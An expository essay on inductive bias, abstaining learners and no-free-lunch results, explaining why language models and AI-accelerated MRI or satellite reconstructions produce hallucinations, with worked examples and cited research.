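A learner can make progress by considering fewer than 256 labellings. The rules it considers form its hypothesis class. Suppose first that taste is either constant or depends on a single feature. This one-feature class has eight rules: "always tasty", "always bad" and, for each feature, "tasty exactly when it is present" and "tasty exactly when it is absent". The bad taste of 000 eliminates "always tasty" and the three rules about absence. The bad taste of 100, 010 and 001 eliminates the three rules about presence. Only "always bad" survives, so if the true rule is in the class, 110 and 111 taste bad. Both predictions are justified generalisations, and she could have made them without tasting 011 and 101.

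Suppose instead that a bowl is tasty exactly when it has all of some chosen features, or that no bowl is tasty. This class also has eight rules, one for each of the seven ways to choose one or more features, plus "never tasty". The six tastings eliminate five and leave three.

| Surviving rule | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Never tasty | bad | bad |
| Tasty when hot and bright | tasty | tasty |
| Tasty when hot, bright and free of bad smell | bad | tasty |

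The three rules disagree about both bowls, so a learner that considers this class should abstain. Presenting "110 is bad" as known would be fabrication. The same claim is fully supported under the one-feature class, although the data are the same and the two classes are the same size.

If the second learner also assumes that the three surviving rules are equally probable, she can conclude that 110 is bad with probability two thirds and that 111 is tasty with the same probability. Under the earlier scoring, where a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing then beats abstaining if *L* is less than 2. She would have support for saying that 110 is probably bad, but saying outright that it is bad would still overstate what she knows.

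In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one extension of its data over others. Examples include a restricted hypothesis class, a preference for simple rules, and a preference for "green" over "grue".

### Answering only when the surviving rules agree

The method used on the bowls works for any class of rules that a learner can search. The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and answers a new question only if all of these rules give the same answer. If the true rule is in the class and the examples are correct, no example can eliminate the true rule, so any answer the remaining rules agree on is the true rule's answer. Under these assumptions, the learner never makes a false claim. It also never fabricates, because it answers only when the examples and the class allow just one answer.

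Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learner reliable if it never misclassifies anything, though it may answer "I don't know". A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable too, so they also required that the learner rarely abstain. One example is a simplified version of the American tax rules on who counts as a dependent. The definition is too complicated to learn in one go, so a teacher breaks it into steps such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". Each step has few enough candidate rules for the learner to keep a full list. In later lessons it uses only those examples on which all the remaining candidates for the earlier steps agree. The finished program can answer "I don't know" when asked about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter.

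Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a harsher setting, in which an adversary may choose the questions. After each "I don't know", the learner is told the correct answer. It abstains only when the rules that fit all the answers so far disagree, so each correct answer eliminates at least one of them. With |*H*| rules in the class, it can abstain at most |*H*| − 1 times. They imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups of drinkers but only 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can learn to predict fights without ever being wrong, saying "I don't know" at most 379 times.

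El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no cleverer method could answer more questions without risking an error. Suppose another method answers a question on which two surviving rules disagree. At least one of those rules contradicts its answer. If that rule were true, the method could have received the same examples and would have given the same answer, which would be wrong.

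### The cost in unanswered questions

Suppose the oatmeal eater starts with no data and meets the eight kinds of bowl in the order listed above, with 110 and 111 last, and all of them taste bad. With the one-feature class, she abstains on the first four and correctly predicts the other four. With the all-of-these-features class, she can predict that 000 is bad before tasting anything, because every rule in the class says so. She then has to abstain on all seven remaining kinds, which is the maximum for a class of eight rules.

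Li and colleagues note that for the second class, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2^(*n*/2), where *n* is the number of features. For 40 features, that is about a million abstentions. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, or 41 for 40 features.

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show that allowing a learner a single mistake reduces the maximum number of abstentions from |*H*| − 1 to about √(2|*H*|). For 1,000 rules, the maximum drops from 999 to about 45. In the basic version of their method, the learner follows the majority of surviving rules when the minority is smaller than √|*H*|, and abstains otherwise. If the majority is wrong, only that small minority survives, and the learner can finish without risking another mistake.

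An answer has weaker support when a large majority of the rules agree on it than when all of them do. A majority makes the answer probable only if the rules are about equally likely, which the definition of the class doesn't guarantee. Still, a learner that makes a claim only when all the rules agree will withhold many claims that most people would consider well supported.

### How many examples a learner needs

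Most learning systems do not wait for unanimity. They pick one rule that fits the data and use it to answer everything. A standard result, which Rivest and Sloan also use, gives the number of examples that makes this fairly safe. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of cases. A bad rule fits one randomly chosen example with probability less than 1 − *ε*, so it fits *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is less than |*H*|*e*^(−*εm*). To keep this chance below *δ*, it is enough to have

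*m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.*

If |*H*| = 1,000, *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, the sum of the logarithms is ln 1,000 + ln 100 ≈ 11.51, and dividing by 0.05 gives about 230.3. So 231 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that every surviving rule is right on at least 95 per cent of cases.

The learner that is never wrong needs many more examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee contains |*H*| where the formula above has its logarithm. It requires about 14,000 examples for us to be 99 per cent sure that the learner answers at least 95 per cent of questions. Part of this increase is unavoidable in the worst case, since their lower bound implies that some classes of 1,000 rules need at least about 2,500 examples.

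When a learner chooses from an infinite class of rules, in the worst case it abstains on every new point. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe points on two arcs that curve towards each other like reversed brackets, with a straight line passing between them. However many points the learner has seen, some line that fits them all would cut off the next one, so the lines that fit the data never all agree about a new point. If the points instead come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the learner abstains on a smaller share of them as data accumulate. A computer can check whether the lines agree without listing infinitely many of them. It adds the new point to the data with one label and then with the other, and tests each time whether a line can still separate the two groups. If both tests succeed, the learner abstains.

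All these methods assume that some rule in the class is perfect. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv drop that assumption and show that a learner free to abstain can still match the best rule in its class on the questions it answers. That rule may make mistakes, so the learner can still give wrong answers.

The figure of 231 depends on the assumption that examples and future cases come independently from the same source, and it limits only the error rate over all future cases together. If hot, bright bowls make up 4 per cent of breakfasts, a rule that is wrong about all of them can still be 95 per cent accurate. The bound therefore supports the claim that most predictions will be right, but it gives no particular support to the prediction about 111. Wolpert counted only errors on kinds of case the learner had not seen, whereas the standard theory also counts predictions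 about kinds it has seen.

### Who justifies the class?

Wolpert read his theorem as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so nobody can formally justify preferring one to another. He illustrated this with cross-validation, a common procedure that tests several learners on data withheld from training and chooses the most accurate. Anti-cross-validation chooses the least accurate, and under the uniform weighting it does equally well on unseen cases. Wolpert did not claim that the two perform equally well in practice. He argued that anyone who rejects the uniform weighting has to show that the true weighting favours their method, and that for any two methods, as many weightings favour one as the other.

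Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that anyone who counts all weightings equally is assuming uniformity again, one level higher, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for this assumption. Without it, a weaker theorem remains. For every learner that relies on data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this weaker kind about learners that guess each digit in an endless series of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. A learner succeeds on a series if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its guesses determine the rest of the series, so each finite opening has at most one continuation without further mistakes. We can therefore number the successes one, two, three and so on, as we can the finite openings, but there are too many endless series to number this way.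 So every learner fails on incomparably more series than it succeeds on.

Even so, some methods are better than others. For any method, there is a series on which it fails. A second method can predict that series until a digit differs from it, then copy the first method. The second method succeeds wherever the first does and on at least one more series. Every method can be improved in this way, so no method is best.

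Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose treating a standard learning algorithm as a procedure with two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, so that the fair test is how well it does with the class it receives. Empirical risk minimisation, probably the most common method, picks the rule with the fewest errors on the examples. If examples and future cases come independently from the same source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|*H*|/(2*m*)), where |*H*| is the number of rules and *m* the number of examples. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, that is about 6 percentage points. Picking the rule with the most errors instead gives a result close to the worst rule in the class.

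The bowls example is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Given the one-feature class, the sensible procedure picks "always bad" and its reverse picks "always tasty". Averaged over all four remaining labellings, the two procedures are equally accurate. But only one of those labellings belongs to the class, and under it the sensible procedure gets both bowls right and its reverse gets both wrong.

This justifies the procedure, but someone still has to justify the class. Data can sometimes refute a class. If 111 were tasty, no one-feature rule would fit the data, and Li and colleagues' method would detect that the true rule lay outside the class. But the six tastings fit both classes, so they can't distinguish between them. Holding out some of the six as a test would not help, because the rule that every bowl is bad belongs to both classes and passes any test on those bowls. Cross-validation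 can choose between classes when the test cases bear on their differences, but someone still has to choose which classes to compare.

The oatmeal eater might appeal to what she knows about cooking, but she learned that through earlier inductions, which had assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this threatens an endless regress. They say it soon reaches assumptions that no machine-learning method produced, and justifying those is Hume's problem of induction. On their account, the no-free-lunch theorems correspond to the half of Hume's argument about what reasoning alone can establish, and do not make his scepticism any worse.

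Their position is more useful than Wolpert's for telling supported claims from invented ones, because anyone who knows the class and the data can repeat the eliminations and check whether a claim follows.

### True training data are not enough

A learner that classifies bowls has to respond to whatever bowl it is given, whereas a language model produces its own sentences. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, investigated when a model trained only on true sentences can learn to produce only true ones. They use "hallucination" to mean falsehood, so a model's hallucination rate is the probability that its output lies outside *T*, the set of facts.

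Their main negative result concerns a learner that must choose between two ready-made models. Numbers between 0 and 1 stand in for sentences. One model produces numbers spread evenly over the lower half of this range, and the other over the upper half. In one possible world, the facts are all the numbers in the lower half and a large but finite set of numbers scattered over the upper half. In a second world, the two halves are swapped. In both worlds, every training example is a fact, and on average half the examples come from each half of the range.

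If there are enough scattered facts, a training set will usually contain no repeats, and without repeats, data from the two worlds look exactly alike. The learner therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the wrong model in at least one of the worlds. That model's outputs are false with probability 1, because a number picked uniformly from a continuous range has zero probability of matching any of a finite set of facts. More data does not solve the problem, because a pair of worlds like this exists for any number of examples.

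A learner that can build any model can avoid falsehood by repeating its training examples, but it then produces nothing new. To do better, it needs an assumption about the facts. Wu and colleagues assume that *T* belongs to a class of finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that a class can sort into facts and non-facts in every possible way. (For the bowls, the class of all 256 labellings has dimension 8, and the one-feature class has dimension 3.) Their learner keeps every candidate set of facts that contains all the training examples. It then chooses the most informative model that gives each of these sets a probability of at least 1 − *ε*.

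This is almost the unanimity rule, applied to producing sentences instead of classifying cases. With enough examples, such a model very probably has a hallucination rate of at most *ε* and is at least as informative as the source of its training data. The user can choose how to measure informativeness, for example by the share of outputs that were not in the training set. Wu and colleagues say their method is too slow to run in practice.

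A good assumption about the facts does not help a model that cannot limit its output to what the data support. Wu and colleagues imagine two candidate sets of 100 facts that share exactly one fact, and training data that only repeat that fact. If the learner must choose between two models, each of which draws evenly from one of the sets, then in at least one of the two possible worlds it has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong model. In that case, 99 per cent of its output is false. A learner that was not restricted to these two models would repeat only the shared fact.

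These are worst-case constructions, and they give no estimate of how often an actual chatbot says false things. They do rule out the idea that clean data would be enough without assumptions, even for facts that follow a pattern. (Arbitrary facts such as birthdays pose a separate problem for calibrated models.)

### The open-world argument

The guarantees for abstaining learners hold only if the true rule is in the class, and most guarantees about error rates also require future cases to come from the same source as the examples. Xu argues that a system meant for general use can't rely on such conditions. In what Xu calls a closed world, the training data represent the cases to come, and enough data can make hallucinations rare. In an open world, there is no limit on the times, places and tasks the system may face, so no finite experience guarantees success. Xu cites Bertrand Russell's example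 of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and learns to expect food then, but one day is slaughtered instead.

Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In false memorisation, the output contradicts something in the training data, and further training can correct it. In false generalisation, the system extends its data in a plausible way that turns out to be wrong. Xu considers the second type a by-product of the ability to generalise, and therefore inevitable in an open world. This argument differs from an earlier proof by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, who showed that in some possible world any language model makes infinitely many errors. Bowen Xu objects that their proof needs infinitely many different inputs. Real prompts and answers have a maximum length, so a large enough training set could in principle contain them all.

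The open-world argument shows that a system that generalises will sometimes be wrong, as Hume's argument already implied, but it doesn't show that the system has to fabricate. The turkey's expectation, like the commuter's about the bus, was false but supported, assuming the farm's routine would continue. Xu's definition of hallucination covers such errors as well as invented answers, so the claim that hallucination is inevitable follows partly from the definition.

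The oatmeal eater can tell other people which class of rules she assumed, and they can object before anyone eats. But a language model's inductive bias comes from its architecture and training, and nobody can list the rules it could learn or check whether those that fit the data make the same prediction.

Xu accepts that hallucinations can become negligible when the tasks and circumstances are narrow enough. The breakfast table is narrow enough with eight kinds of bowl, but not once the cook starts adding salt to some of them, because there are then sixteen kinds and she has tasted six.

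## Medical scans rebuilt from incomplete measurements

In a fast medical scan, engineers skip some measurements on purpose, whereas the oatmeal eater's data had gaps because she had not yet tasted every kind of bowl. The engineers know exactly which measurements are missing, so they can calculate which parts of the finished image the remaining measurements determine.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to picture the inside of the body. Each measurement gives the strength of one wave-like pattern of light and dark across a whole slice, and a computer adds the patterns up to form an image. A slice of 320 × 320 pixels has 102,400 unknown brightness values, and a complete scan collects enough measurements to work out all of them. That takes minutes, and the patient has to lie still. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller,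 2025) lists greater comfort, shorter waiting lists and less disturbance from movement among the advantages of faster scans. The scanner can save time by skipping most of the patterns. At eightfold acceleration it makes about 12,800 measurements, too few to determine 102,400 values.

Developers train a neural network to fill in what a fast scan leaves unmeasured. They take complete scans, delete most of the measurements, and adjust the network's parameters until its output from the remaining ones resembles the complete image. When the network later receives a fast scan of a new patient, it fills in the missing patterns with ones typical of its training images. Hospitals already use such networks, including Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product from Siemens Healthineers. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, it cut the time for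 one type of brain scan from 3 minutes 51 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds.

### Two pixels and one measurement

If a scanner measures only the sum of an image's two pixels and the reading is 10, the images (5, 5) and (9, 1) fit it equally well, as do infinitely many others. The reading contains no information about the difference between the pixels, so the prior determines that difference in the finished image. A program that prefers smooth images returns (5, 5). One that prefers the fewest bright pixels returns (10, 0) or (0, 10). A network trained only on images whose left pixel was nine times as bright as the right one returns (9, 1).

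Brightness can't be negative, so the possible images lie on a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). By Pythagoras's theorem, its length is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. Any single answer is at least half that distance, about 7.1, from one end or the other, because if it were closer to both, the ends would be less than 14.1 apart. So every program is wrong by at least 7.1 about some object. The answer (5, 5) limits the largest possible error to this minimum.

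Now suppose we know that the two pixels are equal. Then (5, 5) is the only image that fits the reading of 10. The added assumption has shrunk the range of possible images from 14.1 to zero without another measurement, much as the choice of hypothesis class settled the taste of the untried bowls.

### Measured and null components

The image (9, 1) is the sum of (5, 5) and (4, −4). The reading determines the first part. The second part adds up to zero, so it doesn't affect the reading. The patterns that produce a zero in every measurement make up the scanner's null space. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same split to any scanner whose measurements are weighted sums of pixel values. Every image is the sum of a measured component, which determines the readings, and a null component, which has no effect on them. Engineers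 can calculate the split before scanning a patient because it depends only on how the scanner works.

Noise complicates the split. Suppose a second, very weak detector records one hundredth of the difference between the two pixels. The two readings together determine both pixels, so the null space strictly contains only a blank image. But an error of 0.05 in the second reading would change the calculated difference by 5. Bhadra and colleagues therefore set a tolerance for noise and treat any part of the image as null if the scanner measures it too weakly to recover it within that tolerance.

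Bhadra and colleagues use "hallucination" for false structures that come from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced. An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstructed one, mixes such structures with errors from other causes, such as noise or an inaccurate model of the scanner. They instead define separate hallucination maps for the measured and null components. Suppose a program returns (9, 1) for an object that is really (6, 4). The measured components agree, because both images add up to 10. The null components are (4, −4) and (1, −1), so the program's error in the part it had to fill in is (3, −3).

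Calculating this second error requires the true image. Developers have it when they test a program on complete scans or simulated objects, but a doctor with a new patient does not.

### Accuracy and stability

A network can do well on test images and still be unreliable, because small changes in the measurements can greatly change its output. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) trace this instability to the null space, also called the kernel. It arises when a network correctly reconstructs two images that differ mainly in their null components.

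In the scanner with the additional weak detector, that detector reads 0 for (5, 5) and 0.08 for (9, 1). A network that gets both images right must turn a change of 0.08 in the reading into a change of about 5.7 in the image, a seventyfold magnification. Noise that adds 0.08 to the reading for (5, 5) therefore makes the network produce a bright left pixel that does not exist, and noise that subtracts 0.08 from the reading for (9, 1) makes it remove one that does. A program that ignored the weak detector and always answered (5, 5) would be immune to this noise, but it would never get (9, 1) right.

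Gottschling and colleagues prove that the problem does not depend on a network's architecture and that ordinary random noise can trigger it. In one experiment, they tried 100 random noise patterns on a network for MRI and picked the one with the worst effect. They repeated the test with 20 new patterns and with just one. A false dark area appeared in the network's image each time.

They also compare networks with sparse regularisation, an older technique that looks for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple mathematical description. In some cases a network makes smaller errors, but it is then unstable, and it becomes more unstable as its advantage grows. Adding just two training images can destabilise a network, even if they closely resemble images already in the training set. High accuracy on test images therefore can't by itself show that a detail in a new image came from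 the measurements.

### When false details are unavoidable

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, worked out exactly when false details can occur. Their theory starts from a set *M* of images that count as possible, such as all realistic brain scans, and an upper limit *ε* on the noise. The feasible set of a measurement *y* contains every possible image that could have produced it:

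*F(y) = {x in M : ‖f(x) − y‖ < ε},*

where *f(x)* is the measurement that image *x* would give without noise. The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between any two images in it. Leaving noise aside, the two-pixel reading has a feasible set of diameter 14.1 if *M* contains all non-negative images, and of diameter zero if *M* contains only images with equal pixels.

Iagaru and colleagues use "hallucination" for a realistic but false detail. Suppose the true image is *x*, and another possible image, *x + d*, differs from it by a detail *d*, such as a cyst. A program hallucinates *d* at size *η* if its output from the measurements of *x* is within *η* of *x + d* and at least *η* away from *x*. This must hold for every noise pattern in a set, and the output must exactly equal *x + d* for at least one of them.

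The main theorem concerns programs with realistic outputs that are also consistent, which means that a simulated scan of the output matches the actual measurements to within the noise limit. For *η* up to half the size of *d*, such a program hallucinates *d* on *x* if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. For at least one of the noise patterns that make the two images produce the same measurements, it reconstructs *x + d* perfectly.
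2. For all of these noise patterns, its error on *x + d* is at most *η*.

The program hallucinates because it is too accurate on *x + d*, the image with the detail. The images *x* and *x + d* give identical measurements, so the program returns the same output for both. If that output is nearly perfect for *x + d*, it is wrong about *x* by almost the entire detail. For example, a program that returns (9, 1) for a reading of 10 is exactly right if the object is (9, 1), but it invents a bright pixel if the object is (5, 5). Both conditions concern accuracy on *x + d*, so researchers can test them without knowing what was in the scanner.

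The theory also limits the size of a false detail. If a program is consistent, the detail changes the measurements by at most 2*ε*, because a simulated scan of either image comes within *ε* of the actual reading. The detail itself can be no larger than the diameter of the feasible set, so it cannot exceed 14.1 in the two-pixel example.

Small false details, on the other hand, are inevitable. If the feasible set has diameter *D*, a consistent program that returns one realistic image will hallucinate, at any size below *D*/2, on at least one object that fits the measurements. The same is true of a program whose output hardly changes with noise, so the common practice of adding noise to the training data doesn't prevent this. A particular patient's image isn't necessarily wrong, since the program may fail only on other objects.

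A program can avoid this result by returning a wide enough range of images. Showing both (10, 0) and (0, 10) would amount to abstaining on the difference between the pixels. A single sharp image looks equally definite everywhere, including in the parts that the network filled in. If the program returns only one image, the only remedy is to shrink the feasible set. More measurements or less noise would shrink it by improving the data. Ruling out more images as impossible would also shrink it, but only by strengthening the assumptions.

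### Checks that do not need the true image

Iagaru and colleagues propose two checks for use when nobody knows the true image. The first requires a large library of images. A computer simulates a scan of each image, keeps the images whose simulated scans match the new measurement to within the noise limit, and finds the two that differ most. Any single reconstruction must differ from at least one of these two by at least half the distance between them. An expert can then judge from the pair whether the difference matters. As the library grows to cover all possible images, the calculated distance rises towards the true maximum. A large distance is therefore a real warning, but a small one may only mean that the library lacks the relevant images.

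The second check concerns a particular detail and works only for scanners whose measurements are weighted sums. Suppose a network has returned (5, 5), and a doctor wonders whether it has missed 4 units of extra brightness on the left. Adding (4, 0) would raise the sum to 14, which contradicts the reading. But (4, 0) is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2), and (2, −2) lies in the null space. Adding only (2, −2) gives (7, 3), which fits the reading exactly. If the altered image looks realistic and the detail is still recognisable, the measurements can't show whether the detail is there. If removing the measured part, (2, 2), has made the detail unrecognisable, the scanner would have registered the detail had it been there, so the doctor can trust the network's image on that point.

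Iagaru and colleagues tried both checks on more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of scans, with a simulated eightfold acceleration. The library search failed because even the two slices with the most similar measurements differed by more than noise could explain. Pasting in details worked better. The researchers added blood vessels to one scan, removed them from another, and inserted a pineal gland cyst into a third. The altered images looked realistic, yet the network's reconstructions did not show the changes. If a patient had had that cyst, the network would have left it out. Much of a larger mass, however, lay in the measured component. What remained after the null-space calculation therefore looked quite unlike the original, and no consistent program could have invented the mass in its original form.

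In a larger test, they replaced the fluid-filled ventricle in the middle of the brain with one from another scan, and compared the network's errors on 1,686 pairs of original and altered images. The larger error in each pair was rarely as low as half the distance between the two images, but was of the same order of magnitude. The network usually produced a ventricle that matched neither image.

These tests simulated a scanner with a single receiving coil. Most modern scanners use several coils, as *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* (2025) points out, and researchers often use single-coil data as a simplified test. These coils record overlapping information, so a cyst that is invisible in the simulation might leave a trace in a hospital scan.

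The library search succeeded on photographs from the Sentinel-2 satellites. The task was to sharpen images from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels, replacing each pixel with 16. Matches between whole photographs were very unlikely with only 179 pairs of images, so the researchers cut the images into more than 160,000 small patches. In a random sample of 1,000 patches, the sharpening network's error was close to the theoretical minimum of half the diameter. This suggests that its answers lay near the middle of the feasible set, like (5, 5) in the two-pixel example, avoiding large errors but losing sharpness.

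One patch that fitted a low-resolution photograph showed farmland in the middle of a forest, so anyone who rejects it is relying on what they know about landscapes. In another photograph, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with dilapidated ones. The result fitted the measurements and looked realistic, so no program could tell the buildings' condition from the low-resolution image. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses from another image, the houses only became blurred, so the original measurements showed that something was there.

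### Whether the network can flag its own inventions

Some programs produce many images from the same measurements and treat the areas where the images differ as uncertain. This works in the two-pixel example if the program draws evenly from all possible images, because the difference between the pixels will then vary widely. But a program that learned only from images with equal pixels would return (5, 5) every time and report no uncertainty. The variation depends on the same prior as the images, so it can't be used to detect a wrong prior.

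Iagaru and colleagues found both problems in their experiments. They fed the MRI network ten noisy versions of the measurements from a scan with an inserted anomaly. The network left the anomaly out each time, and its outputs were roughly ninety times closer to one another than to the true image. In a satellite example, they drew eleven images from a network that uses random numbers. The details varied between images, but all eleven differed from the image the researchers had taken as the truth.

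An outside checker can do better on the measured component by simulating a scan of the finished image and comparing the result with the actual readings. This exposes any invented detail that the scanner would have registered. Invented details in the null component always pass this test because they don't change the simulated readings. Discarding images that look improbable would not catch them either, since these false details are by definition realistic.

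### Deep Resolve Boost in clinical use

Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, also looked for false structures in scans of patients, comparing accelerated scans with standard ones. According to results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases and at least as good as the standard scan's in 95.7 per cent of sequences (series of images made with one set of scanner settings). Yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, which are image features that do not correspond to anything in the body. Artefacts already present in the standard scan were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent. The outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clear.

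In two patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but they contained new marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for signs of disease. Other scans of the same patients, including detailed three-dimensional ones, provided an external check and showed no lesions there.

Some of the new artefacts may have come from the scanner or from the accelerated measurements, so the figure of 84.8 per cent is not the rate at which the network invents anatomy. In the manufacturer's advice to users, Zeller explains that removing noise can make known artefacts easier to see, and that faster scanning moves some of them to other places, such as tissue from outside the field of view that appears folded into the picture.

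Other clinical results are more favourable. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes a study by Altmann and colleagues of 211 participants, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. Accelerated and conventional scans were interchangeable on most measures of quality, and readers felt more confident in their diagnoses with the accelerated scans. This is good evidence for using fast scans in patients with suspected strokes. However, strokes are common, and a network's training images may well include many of them, so the result is weak evidence about lesions absent from those images.

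### A lesion missing from the training images

Bhadra and colleagues warn that patients can have abnormalities that even a large training set does not contain. In an extreme example, Gottschling and colleagues took a network that had learned to reconstruct images made up of ellipses and gave it measurements of an image that also contained a bird and the logo of a mathematical society. The network erased both additions and distorted even the familiar ellipse above them.

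A missing training example does not always have this effect. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits but withheld every 1, 3 and 4. Without noise, no two digits in the training collection blurred to the same image, so each blurred image had only one possible original. The network trained without noise produced no visible hallucinations on the first 100 test images, and it reconstructed even the three digits it had never seen. Networks trained with noise did worse, and at the highest noise level a 4 could be reconstructed as a 9.

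Whether a computer can detect that a network has erased a rare lesion therefore depends largely on how much of the lesion lies in the measured component. If the lesion clearly affects the measurements, a simulated scan of the network's output will disagree with them. But if the lesion lies almost entirely in the null component, the healthy-looking image and the true one fit the measurements equally well.

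The library check can also miss such a lesion. If every image in the library has equal pixels, the calculated diameter for a reading of 10 is zero, so the answer (5, 5) appears unambiguous even if the patient's true image is (9, 1). Adding (9, 1) to the library raises the diameter for the same reading to 5.7. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different sets of possible images. For MRI, the researchers also did not know the right noise limit, which affects which images fit. The null space does not depend on which images are considered possible, because calculating it requires only an accurate model of the scanner.

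We can ask how probable each image is instead of only whether it is possible, but the answer also depends on assumptions. Suppose that among people whose scan reads 10, one in 1,000 has a lesion that makes the image (9, 1), and the rest have the image (5, 5). As with the two spring formulas, the data fit both images equally well, so the probability of a lesion is still one in 1,000 after the scan. The data and the prior together support the claim that a person picked at random from this population probably has the image (5, 5).

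But doctors mostly scan people who have symptoms. If one in five patients with a particular symptom has the lesion, the probability after the scan is still one in five, and a network that returns (5, 5) for all of them is wrong about every patient who has it. In a real brain, the measured part often contains clues to the rest. For example, a growing mass may push the surrounding tissue aside, and a network can learn to use such signs if its training images include them. If a small lesion leaves no such signs, the doctor should still suspect it even when the tissue in the image looks healthy. She needs another scan that measures some of the skipped patterns, ideally those in which the lesion would show up most strongly.

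## Birthdays: facts that follow no pattern

On 11 May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Other facts about a person give almost no evidence of their birthday. Someone who has read all of Kalai's research without seeing the date has no more reason to say 15 June than 16 June. If the model's training data did not include the date, each answer was a fabrication, and a correct guess would have been one too.

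### Arbitrary and systematic facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, from systematic ones, which follow from a learnable rule. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen this pair. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday.

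Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on what else the data contain. If they include a woman's birthday and the fact that she has a twin brother, his birthday is no longer arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala make a similar exception for people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day.

Models also get facts wrong when the facts follow a pattern, but for a different reason. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count directly. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Spelling out the word solved this problem, but no method can work out a birthday that the data don't determine.

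### Estimating what a sample leaves out

A training set contains only some birthdays. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source is not in the sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this probability from the sample alone, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of statements that occur exactly once.

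Suppose a sample contains ten birthday statements. Four give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and three other people's birthdays appear once each. If we set aside one of the ten at random, it is new to the other nine only if its person appears once, which has a probability of 3/10. A fresh statement should therefore give a new person's birthday about three times in ten.

The same result follows from algebra. Let *q* be the probability that a particular statement appears on any one draw. It is absent from *N* draws with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)^*N* to the expected missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability *Nq*(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1), so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1) to the expected share of statements that occur once. The two amounts differ only by a factor of 1 − *q*, which is close to 1 for rare statements. The total difference over all statements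 is at most 1/*N*.

If 200,000 of 1,000,000 sampled birthday statements occur once, about 20 per cent of the probability lies on birthdays that the sample lacks. Kalai and colleagues give a margin of error that holds with probability at least 1 − *γ*:

*1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).*

For 99 per cent confidence, *γ* is 0.01 and ln 400 is about 5.99. With *N* at a million, the margin is 0.0059, so the missing mass is between 19.4 and 20.6 per cent. This is a share of mentions. The share of people whose birthdays are missing may be much larger, because those people are rarely mentioned. The calculation also assumes that the statements are independent draws from one source, which is only roughly true of text collected from the web.

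### From missing facts to false statements

Suppose a model learns from these million statements and then produces its own. About 20 per cent of the source's statements give birthdays that are missing from the sample, so if the model imitates the source, about 20 per cent of its statements should do so too. The model has no way to pick the right dates for these, so nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala turned this argument into a theorem, which holds even if the training data contain no errors.

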